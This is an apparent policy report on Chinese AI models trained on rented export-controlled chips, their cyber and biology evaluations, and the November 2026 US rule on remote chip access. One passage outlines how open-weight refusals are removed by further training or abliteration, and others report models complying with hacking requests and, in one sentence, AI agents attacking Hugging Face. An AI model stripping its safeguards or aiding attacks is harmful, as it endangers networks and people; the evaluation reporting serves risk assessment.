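The evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained its models on chips inside China. In February 2026 a US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which were probably in its own data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The six sources for The Information's earlier report on smuggled chips also said the chips were in China, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. If these accounts are right, DeepSeek's models are evidence about smuggling, and we can learn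 very little about renting from them.

INF Tech is the best-documented case of a Chinese company renting controlled chips, but nobody has published evidence that its models for finance and health care are dangerous. The strongest evidence of dangerous abilities is about other companies.

### How well Chinese models can hack

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have published most of the useful tests. CAISI evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, the parent agency of BIS.

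In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then counted the months between its release and that of an earlier closed model with a similar score. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

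On The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking. That puts DeepSeek more than seven months behind on long attacks, so the headline figure slightly understates its lag.

CAISI (2026) also found a longer lag for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about eight months across five subjects, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate is more believable because it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests are not public, so a developer could not have trained a model on their answers. On difficult capture-the-flag problems, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored an estimated 32 percent, based on a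 subset of the problems.

A lag in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought an unusually large jump in ability in April 2026, and the Chinese models in UK AISI's study had caught up only with models from before it. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jump.

The UK study did not test Kimi K3, which was already out, though its weights were not yet public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each one into the most powerful attack it can. An attack at the highest level lets the attacker run any code on the target machine.

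| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited at the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, again on a simulated network with no defenders. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anything from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

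Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar conclusion from separate tests. K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much better than earlier open-weight models. It made progress on Irregular's hardest set of problems, but Irregular could not verify that it had fully solved any of them.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues in CNAS (2026) that people should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. This seems right for open-weight models. A hospital whose network is weak enough for K3 to take over is at risk even if an American model could do it more reliably.

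K3's weak hacking scores may partly reflect how Moonshot trained it. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. He wrote "We have information" in the post that Chiacu reported, but did not publish that information. A Chinese response in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* called on the Americans to "stop smearing" China's achievements. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks answers to advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable would have had few examples to learn from. K3 could also have scored poorly because Moonshot didn't train it much on hacking.

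If the accusation is true, K3's abilities come partly from an American model, and the rented chips account for less of them. The chips would still account for some, because training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a large cluster regardless of where the training text came from.

### What Chinese models know about biology

There is much less evidence on weapons. Chinese models contain a lot of biological knowledge, but nobody seems to have published a trial testing whether they help people make anything dangerous. The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues used only American models.

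The most recent comparison is from Reflection, an American company that published its own open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection gave 13 open-weight models 200 questions about routine laboratory work and failed experiments. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest, at 59.3 percent and 59 percent. The median expert biologist scores below 33 percent, even when answering only questions in their own field.

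Reflection warns that the test does not show whether a model can guide someone through a real experiment or give harmful help. Troubleshooting an ordinary cell culture also falls far short of building a weapon, although a weapons maker would need some of the same knowledge.

Chinese models seem to trail American ones by less in science generally than in hacking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 74 percent of CAISI's hard science questions correctly, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5, but its hacking score was less than half of GPT-5.5's. The gap in science may be smaller partly because the tests are too easy to separate the best models. Both models scored at least 90 percent on another science test.

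Chinese researchers have raised the same concern. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, developed a framework that sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the yellow zone need closer monitoring and more controlled release. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory could not rule out that most leading models were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Many had detailed knowledge and weak safeguards. Like OpenAI's precautionary ratings, this finding means only that the danger was possible.

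In the same report, no model crossed the yellow line for hacking. That result is probably out of date, given K3's performance a year later. The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 difficult scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks.

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform. It initially tracked models from 15 developers for biological, chemical and hacking risks and for loss of human control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In August 2026, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. The platform also tracks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the increase is not specific to Chinese models.

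### Why open weights matter

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models. When a company keeps its weights private, every request passes through its servers, so it can watch for misuse, block some answers and ban users. Anthropic did this to the hackers behind the GTG-1002 campaign. Moonshot can't do the same to someone running K3 on their own machines, and it can't withdraw K3 because other people already have copies.

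The remaining protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. People with the weights can often undo this training fairly cheaply, either by training the model a little more or by a technique called abliteration, which finds the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals and suppresses it. CAISI therefore treats the results of its refusal tests on open-weight models as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the models.

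K3's size is a modest obstacle. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 connected server chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own training, that would cost about $3,000 a day. A criminal gang or an army could afford this. Smaller models are cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

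Open weights also have benefits. Companies can run the models without sending private data to anyone, and researchers can study them directly. Hugging Face used open-weight models to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

### Safeguards in China and the United States

Chinese developers train their models to refuse some requests, but the tested models refuse less often than American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-development tasks without one. It is hard for any developer to decide when a model should refuse such tasks, because defenders also write exploits to test their own systems.

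GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the detail may have been useless. Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking ability or safeguards.

Safeguards on other Chinese models were even less effective. K3's did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when UK AISI asked again. A commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that an earlier DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

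The leading American companies publish much longer accounts of their tests for biological and hacking risks than Chinese companies do, and they have kept some of their best hacking models from the general public. But their most capable models are closed, which gives them options that developers of open-weight models don't have. Some of the difference between the two countries is therefore a difference between closed and open models.

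Reflection is a fairer comparison, because it is American and publishes its weights. Before release, it tested Beam for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control, which is more testing than Z.ai has reported for GLM-5.2. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests in Reflection's own tests, but anyone with the weights could remove its refusals too. Reflection also judged Beam by whether it added to the danger from comparable open-weight models. By that standard, every stronger Chinese model makes it easier for an American company to justify releasing its own.

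American developers do not always do better than Chinese ones. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France.

There are signs of more caution in China. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages, and the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026. A central government white paper had earlier highlighted the risk of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and weapons uses, apparently the first to do so, according to AI Safety in China.

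### Military and intelligence use

China's military has very probably used Chinese AI models, but the public evidence is mostly about ordinary military work, and much of it doesn't show that the developers helped.

The State Department official who told Reuters in June 2025 about DeepSeek's shell companies also said that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that procurement records of the armed forces and their suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times, a count Reuters could not verify. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from military bodies that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

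A tender that names DeepSeek is good evidence that the military wants to use its model, but weak evidence that the company works for the military, because the buyer may only want software built on a model anyone can download. None of these records is about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

US officials have also accused other developers. In January 2025 BIS put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List and said its AI research advanced China's military modernization. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny military ties, according to the Future of Life Institute. Outsiders can't easily check the accusations or the denials. The institute points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have all dropped earlier bans on military use, so it is no longer unusual for a company to work for its own country's armed forces.

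The Chinese military doesn't depend on Chinese models either. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta is an American company and trained Llama on its own chips. The GTG-1002 hackers used Claude, which is also American. So even proof that the military uses a certain model would not show that rented chips gave it a capability it would otherwise lack.

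### The four links

Connecting rented chips to a catastrophe requires showing four things about the same model. The table rates the public evidence for each. "Shown" means outsiders can check documents or test results, and "reported" means officials or journalists' sources have said it. "Inferred" means it follows from other facts, but nobody with direct knowledge has said so publicly. "Absent" means there is no public evidence.

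| Model | The company rented controlled chips abroad | It trained this model on them | The model has a dangerous ability | Someone used the model to cause the feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Reported | Inferred | Shown for weakly defended networks, inferred for weapons | Absent |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Reported | Inferred | Inferred from biology tests | Absent |
| INF Tech's models | Reported | Inferred | Absent | Absent |
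| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Absent (reported attempts only) | Absent | Shown for some hacking tasks | Absent |
| GLM-5.2 | Absent | Absent | Shown for parts of a network attack | Absent |

No public case establishes all four links. Kimi K3 comes closest. Apart from the fourth link, its weakest is the second, because even Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips in Thailand for training.

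The real attacks don't show that a Chinese company trained a dangerous model on rented chips. GTG-1002 had victims, but the model was American. The hackers behind exploit_agent ran some of their models on local machines, which suggests those models had open weights, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. But linking the attack to a particular Chinese developer, let alone to rented chips, would be a guess.

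### What classified evidence could change

The US government may know more than it has published. Payment records, a Thai data center's logs or intercepted messages could show that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, which would confirm the second link, so far only inferred. Intelligence agencies might also know of a weapons program that uses a Chinese model but would be unlikely to disclose this in a public tender.

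Classified evidence would matter less for the third link, because anyone with enough chips can download K3 and repeat the hacking tests. For biology, though, secret tests with dangerous material could be more informative than the public ones, and governments have good reasons not to publish the results.

Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on officials' descriptions of it. Kratsios's statement about Thailand deserves some weight because it was specific and The Information's sources independently confirmed the part about Blackwell chips. It deserves less weight than a published document would, because his government was also publicly arguing that Chinese developers steal American technology.

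The lack of public evidence for the fourth link is only weak evidence that no weapons program has benefited. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that a Chinese weapons program had gained something important from a model trained on rented chips, and a 10 percent chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing would lower the 20 percent only to about 18 percent. The lack of public evidence is more informative about cyberattacks, because victims notice them and security companies like to publish what they find. If the chance of hearing about such an attack were 70 percent, hearing nothing would lower the same 20 percent to about 7 percent.

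## What does the rule of November 2026 require?

The November 2026 rule requires a license to supply controlled chips to a data center outside the United States if the data center will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An operator that already has the chips needs a license before it starts providing that much access. The rule also generally requires a license for controlled chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, unless an American company will receive or use them. BIS can grant these licenses, so the rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies. BIS also claims that some past rentals already needed a license, which lawyers dispute.

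### The new control on data centers

BIS put the main requirement in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a license if all of these are true:

- It is exporting, reexporting or transferring controlled AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software or technology.
- The items are going to a data center anywhere outside the United States.
- The data center gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China.
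- The company has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

National Law Review points out that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not cover computing power rented there. ByteDance could apparently keep renting chips from Oracle in the United States without a license under that section.

The threshold does not depend on how long a rental lasts. Renting out five GB200 racks for a week would seem to need a license, while renting out four for five years would not. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, which was more than twice as high.

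Building the servers outside the United States doesn't avoid the requirement. Under the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, a foreign-made product with a small share of controlled American content can fall outside US export law. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that companies can't rely on those provisions if they know about the restricted use and the product contains, for example, Nvidia GPUs.

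### Which customers and data centers count

The word "for" extends the control to some customers that are not Chinese. In the preamble, the explanation published with the rule, BIS includes customers from elsewhere that train AI models for a D:5 company, take part in such training, or provide models to a D:5 company. For example, the operator of a large cluster in Malaysia needs a license if it knows that a startup in Singapore is renting the cluster to train a model under contract for a bank in Shanghai.

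"Providing" models could cover much more than this. A French AI company might rent chips in Malaysia to run a chatbot with thousands of customers, a few of them Chinese companies. The preamble, read literally, might apply to the French company, although BIS may have meant only companies that hand over a whole model. It is also unclear how much of the French company's computing power would count toward the threshold.

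The rule classifies direct customers by where their headquarters or ultimate parent is, so ByteDance's office in Singapore counts as Chinese. BIS also expects data centers to check whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls a customer "directly or indirectly". According to National Law Review, BIS added this check to keep companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight think the check may broaden "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. A Singaporean company might then count as Chinese if a Chinese investor holds 40 percent of its shares and appoints its board.

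An operator can't get under the threshold by splitting its racks between buildings if the buildings are "linked data centers". These are sites with physical or digital network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". If a cloud company automatically moves jobs between data centers in Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, they would probably count as linked. Two sites that the same company runs separately probably would not count as linked just because both are on the internet.

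Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must add up what separate Chinese customers rent. If three unrelated companies rent two GB200 racks each, none of them exceeds 12 million TPP, but together they have about 15.6 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document doesn't help much, because its summary refers to "companies" and a later passage to "an entity". Counting each company separately would make more sense if the aim is to limit large training runs, since unrelated companies would not normally train a model together. But it would also make it easier for one company to split a rental among several front companies. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies raise the question in their comments to BIS.

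### What a chip seller has to do

A company that sells chips or servers to a foreign data center now has to find out who the data center's customers are. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including checks on ownership and control, and to be able to show it to BIS.

If the data center can't or won't answer, the seller has a "red flag". BIS will presume that the seller knows about a restricted use unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead. In May 2025, BIS only warned companies against avoiding this information. Now a seller that gets no answer is in almost the same position as one that learns a Chinese company will use the chips.

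According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller that ships without a license must also notify the recipient that any later change to the restricted use will need authorization from BIS, and tell it to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. An operator that has received this notice could hardly claim later that it didn't know about the rule.

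Some sellers will have the necessary knowledge without asking. Aivres reportedly found INF Tech as a customer for the 32 racks it sold to Indosat. If it made the same sale today, it would clearly need a license, because it would know who the tenant was and that the racks were far above the threshold.

BIS can also notify a company in writing that it needs a license for particular items and recipients. This "is informed" power lets BIS act on information the company doesn't have, such as intelligence about a tenant's real owner.

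### What a data center operator has to do

An operator that legally imported its chips for other customers still needs a license before using them to give Chinese companies access above the threshold, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale, for instance if it bought the data center later. There is no exception for American operators, according to WilmerHale. This section therefore applies equally to American and Malaysian cloud companies that lease out chips in Malaysia.

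Operators that were providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November to get a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. An operator could therefore miss the deadline because BIS took too long to decide.

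The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which is an unusual penalty. Presumably, BIS could refuse to let the operator buy more chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't specify which prohibition the license would lift, so it is less clear whether continuing an old rental without a license would itself be a violation.

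BIS will review applications case by case, so an operator can't assume approval or refusal. The EAR's license exceptions, which permit certain kinds of transactions without a license, are not available under section 744.24 unless BIS decides otherwise.

The exemption for recommender systems requires a report to BIS. An operator could rent a large cluster to ByteDance without a license under this section if the cluster only ranked videos. If the cluster also trained a language model, the exemption would not apply. An operator that rents out bare machines usually can't see what the tenant is running on them, so it would have to rely on the contract, the tenant's word or some form of monitoring.

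### Five racks and four racks

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center has 20 GB200 racks and wants to lease five of them to a Chinese software company. Each rack has a TPP of 2,592,000, so five total 12,960,000, just over the threshold. Four would total 10,368,000 and fall below it.

If the operator has not yet bought the racks and tells the server company that it plans to lease out five, the server company needs a license to sell them. If the racks are already in the building and a Malaysian bank has been using them, the operator needs a license before it switches them to the Chinese company. If the Chinese company was using all five before the rule was published, the operator has until 17 February to get a license.

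The new control does not require a license for four racks, but the operator has to keep tracking the total. A fifth rack would put the customer over the threshold, even if it were in a linked data center in Indonesia. The older controls on weapons and military intelligence still apply, even to a single rack.

BIS now claims that a separate control from 2023 also requires a license when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power, however small the data center is. If the four leased racks were the operator's whole data center, they would be under the new threshold but over the 50 percent limit.

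| Racks leased to the Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | Share of the data center | Covered by the new control? | Covered by the 2023 control, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 12.96 million | 25% | Yes | No |
| 4 of 20 | 10.37 million | 20% | No | No |
| 4 of 4 | 10.37 million | 100% | No | Yes |

Even in the middle case, the server company would need a license to ship new racks to this operator, because the racks are going to Malaysia.

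### The license requirement for five countries

The rule requires a license for controlled chips and servers going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for and regardless of the 12 million threshold. BIS chose these countries because it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there, so the requirement is mainly about smuggling. It still affects remote access, because many of the data centers that rent to Chinese companies are in Southeast Asia.

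When BIS reviews applications, it will consider US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Governments therefore have a reason to police their data centers even if they don't object to Chinese tenants.

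The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In exchange, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports that list:

- the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional users
- the type, TPP and number of the chips
- the date of the transaction

This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in Malaysia, because the American companies can import chips without waiting for a license. They still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

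Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The rule's summary and its list of main changes name only the other five countries, as does A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). One possible explanation is that exports to the UAE already needed a license under the 2023 rule, and Morrison Foerster says the new rule restores those earlier requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's homepage, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, also lists a July 2026 announcement that the Commerce Department was easing export controls for the UAE. Holland & Knight may therefore be describing an adjusted version of the old requirement. The shorter list does not show that exporters can ship chips to the UAE without a license.

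The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories without a license.

### Comments and guidance

Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

Comments close on 19 January 2027 according to Morrison Foerster, though Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January. The sixtieth day is 18 January, a federal holiday, which would explain the difference. BIS may change the rule in response to the comments, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

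BIS has since posted instructions for the reports that companies must file to qualify for exclusions from the license requirements. It warns that these instructions may change.

### Did the 2023 control already cover some rentals?

The October 2023 control applies to chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In the new preamble, BIS claims that the control was never limited to chips shipped to such an entity, and that "for" also means "on behalf of". One of its examples, which Holland & Knight quotes, is a Chinese company that remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power.

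If BIS is right, companies may have been breaking the law for three years by supplying data centers that they knew would mainly serve a Chinese tenant. BIS says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", which means reporting themselves. A company that does this usually gets a smaller penalty, but it also more or less accepts BIS's interpretation.

The rule could affect deals like INF Tech's rental in Jakarta. Indosat reportedly bought the racks only after INF Tech had signed. If INF Tech uses more than half of the data center's computing power, BIS could argue that Aivres needed a license to sell the racks. The lawyers the Wall Street Journal consulted in 2025 thought the arrangement was legal.

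The wording gives BIS a reasonable argument. BIS wrote "for an entity" in 2023, although "to an entity" would have been the obvious choice if it had meant only the recipient. Its interpretation also fits the control's purpose, which was to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through other countries. A Chinese company gets much the same benefit from renting a data center built for it alone as from owning one. The 50 percent test leaves out ordinary cloud companies with a few Chinese customers.

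But BIS's behavior since 2023 suggests that it didn't read the control this way, or at least didn't say so. When it issued the control, it was still asking the public whether to regulate rented computing power. It corrected the rule in April 2024, and Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that the corrections did not discuss whether further controls on such rentals might follow.

The statement of May 2025 is harder to explain. According to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025), BIS used it to warn data centers about training models for Chinese companies, and based the warning on the controls on weapons and military intelligence. If the 2023 control already covered every data center with mainly Chinese customers, the purpose of the model would not have mattered in those cases. BIS might reply that the statement was only about the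 weapons and military-intelligence controls, but it would have been natural to mention the broader control to the same readers.

BIS had another opportunity on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance on the 2023 control itself. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes the guidance as concerning the headquarters of the entity "receiving the items", even if that entity is in a third country. A remote tenant receives no chips. BIS's November press release also described the new rule as "further aligning" the protections for remote access with the controls on shipments, which suggests that the two previously differed.

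The number is also a problem because the 2023 wording that Holland & Knight quote contains no percentage. A company could not have known from it that 49 percent was acceptable and 51 percent was not. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centers "contestable", and National Law Review calls the interpretation retroactive.

BIS's interpretation is possible, but it would be a weak basis for punishing companies for what they did before November 2026. American courts sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous regulation, but in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said they should rarely do so when a new interpretation would surprise the regulated companies. For later shipments, companies can no longer claim surprise, though they can still argue that BIS is wrong.

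### Does BIS have the authority without a new law?

The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS explicit power over remote access, but BIS issued the rule without it. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. That authority probably differs between new shipments, new uses of chips already abroad, and rentals that began before the rule.

BIS's legal case is strongest for requiring licenses for new shipments of chips. Congress gave it power over exports, and shipping a chip abroad is an export even if BIS requires the license because the chip will later be rented out. BIS has long required licenses for ordinary goods because of what the buyer will do with them. If it can require one for a refrigerator that will store a biological weapon, it can probably require one for a chip that will go into a data center serving Chinese companies.

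New uses of installed chips are a harder case. BIS can argue that leasing a rack to a Chinese company is an in-country transfer because it changes the rack's end user, or at least its end use. Opponents can reply that the operator is still the end user and still uses the rack to sell computing power.

BIS's old letters on cloud computing support the opponents. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the new rule considerably narrows the position BIS took in them, without entirely overturning it. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the letters were about whether the customer receives an export, and the new rule is about whether the operator may use its chips in a certain way. But some operators now need a license to provide a service that BIS had told them was outside its rules.

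The demand that operators get licenses for existing rentals seems to have the weakest legal basis. If a Chinese company leased a cluster in 2025 and is still using it for the same work, there has been no shipment, new user or new use since the rule took effect. BIS has clearer authority to refuse these operators new chips than to forbid them to continue an old rental, which may be why it threatens them with future export restrictions instead of saying that they would be breaking the law.

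The bill is evidence, though not conclusive, that BIS lacks the authority for the rule. BIS lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. But an agency can also ask Congress to confirm a power it already has, to avoid lawsuits. The bill would also cover more than the rule does, since it would let BIS regulate access itself without first finding an export or transfer. Congress might therefore have had a good reason to pass it even if BIS already had the authority for a narrower rule.

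If the question reached a court, the judges would decide for themselves what the statute means. Until 2024 they would often have accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Getting to court may be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that companies normally use to challenge a regulation. A company could still try to argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, or raise this as a defense if BIS penalized it. A data center operator that needs more Nvidia chips might prefer applying for the license to challenging the rule.

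## Would licensing stop a dangerous training run?

Licensing could delay a Chinese company that needs thousands of the best chips for months to train a new general-purpose model. It would do little to stop a developer from adapting an existing model, because that takes so few chips that the developer can get them elsewhere. Even a large run could go ahead without a license if nobody noticed the rental, and the US government largely depends on foreign data center operators to notice it.

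### Other chips for a large run

A company could rent capacity below the 12 million TPP threshold at each of several unlinked sites. This would work less well than one big cluster because chips in different cities exchange results slowly, but Moonshot reportedly managed to combine capacity from two cloud providers. Connecting the sites for one job might make them "linked" under the rule, but a site's operator may not know that its tenant rents the others.

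Regulators have underestimated this kind of substitution before. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the controls of 2022 relied too much on limiting the speed of connections between chips. It says they also overlooked how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, however inefficiently. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

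Hidden ownership is a more serious gap, because a front company could rent a full-sized cluster. Chinese companies have used intermediaries for years. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. An operator can check who owns a customer only as well as company registers allow. Ryan Fedasiuk, a think tank researcher who supports the rule, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Brazil has relatively lax rules on disclosing who runs a business.

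BIS has also treated ownership rules as negotiable. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least half-owned by them. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended that rule until November 2026 (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). The ownership check for data center customers is separate, but a future trade deal could weaken it too.

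Data centers in the United States may be the biggest gap, since the country has more AI computing power than any other. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) interprets the new control as applying only to data centers outside the United States. A Chinese company with something to hide would take a risk by using American data centers, because American investigators can demand records from the provider or seize the machines. Based on the description in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Remote Access Security Act would close this gap.

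Smuggling gets more attractive as renting gets harder, but it could not easily replace renting. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting abroad and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Smuggled supply would have to be more than five times the forecast to replace all the rented capacity.

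Smuggling continues nonetheless. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions the recent discovery of B300 chips in a data center used by China Telecom. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers under oath in a closed session on 1 December 2026 that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

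The US government has approved sales of some H200s to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 758 of them in China would match the threshold cluster, and the buyer would not need to rent chips. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that these sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. But the Chinese government restricted the purchases, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). This route is therefore closed mainly because of Beijing's decision, which could change. President Trump has also suggested allowing Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

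Chinese-made chips can't fill the gap quickly. The consultant Paul Triolo says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia and that Chinese chipmakers haven't kept up with demand, though this could start to change in 2027. Predictions of continued weakness in Chinese chipmaking have been wrong before. CSIS recounts that in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the US controls were meant to allow.

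A large company can use several of these sources at once, so licensing is more likely to slow its next model than to prevent it. The delay would probably be longest for a company that needs one very large cluster soon.

### Adapting a model needs few chips

A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The White House accuses Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. The stronger model's owner then unwillingly supplies much of the computation. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 1 billion tokens of answers would take about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which 64 H100s could do in two and a half hours at 40 percent utilization.

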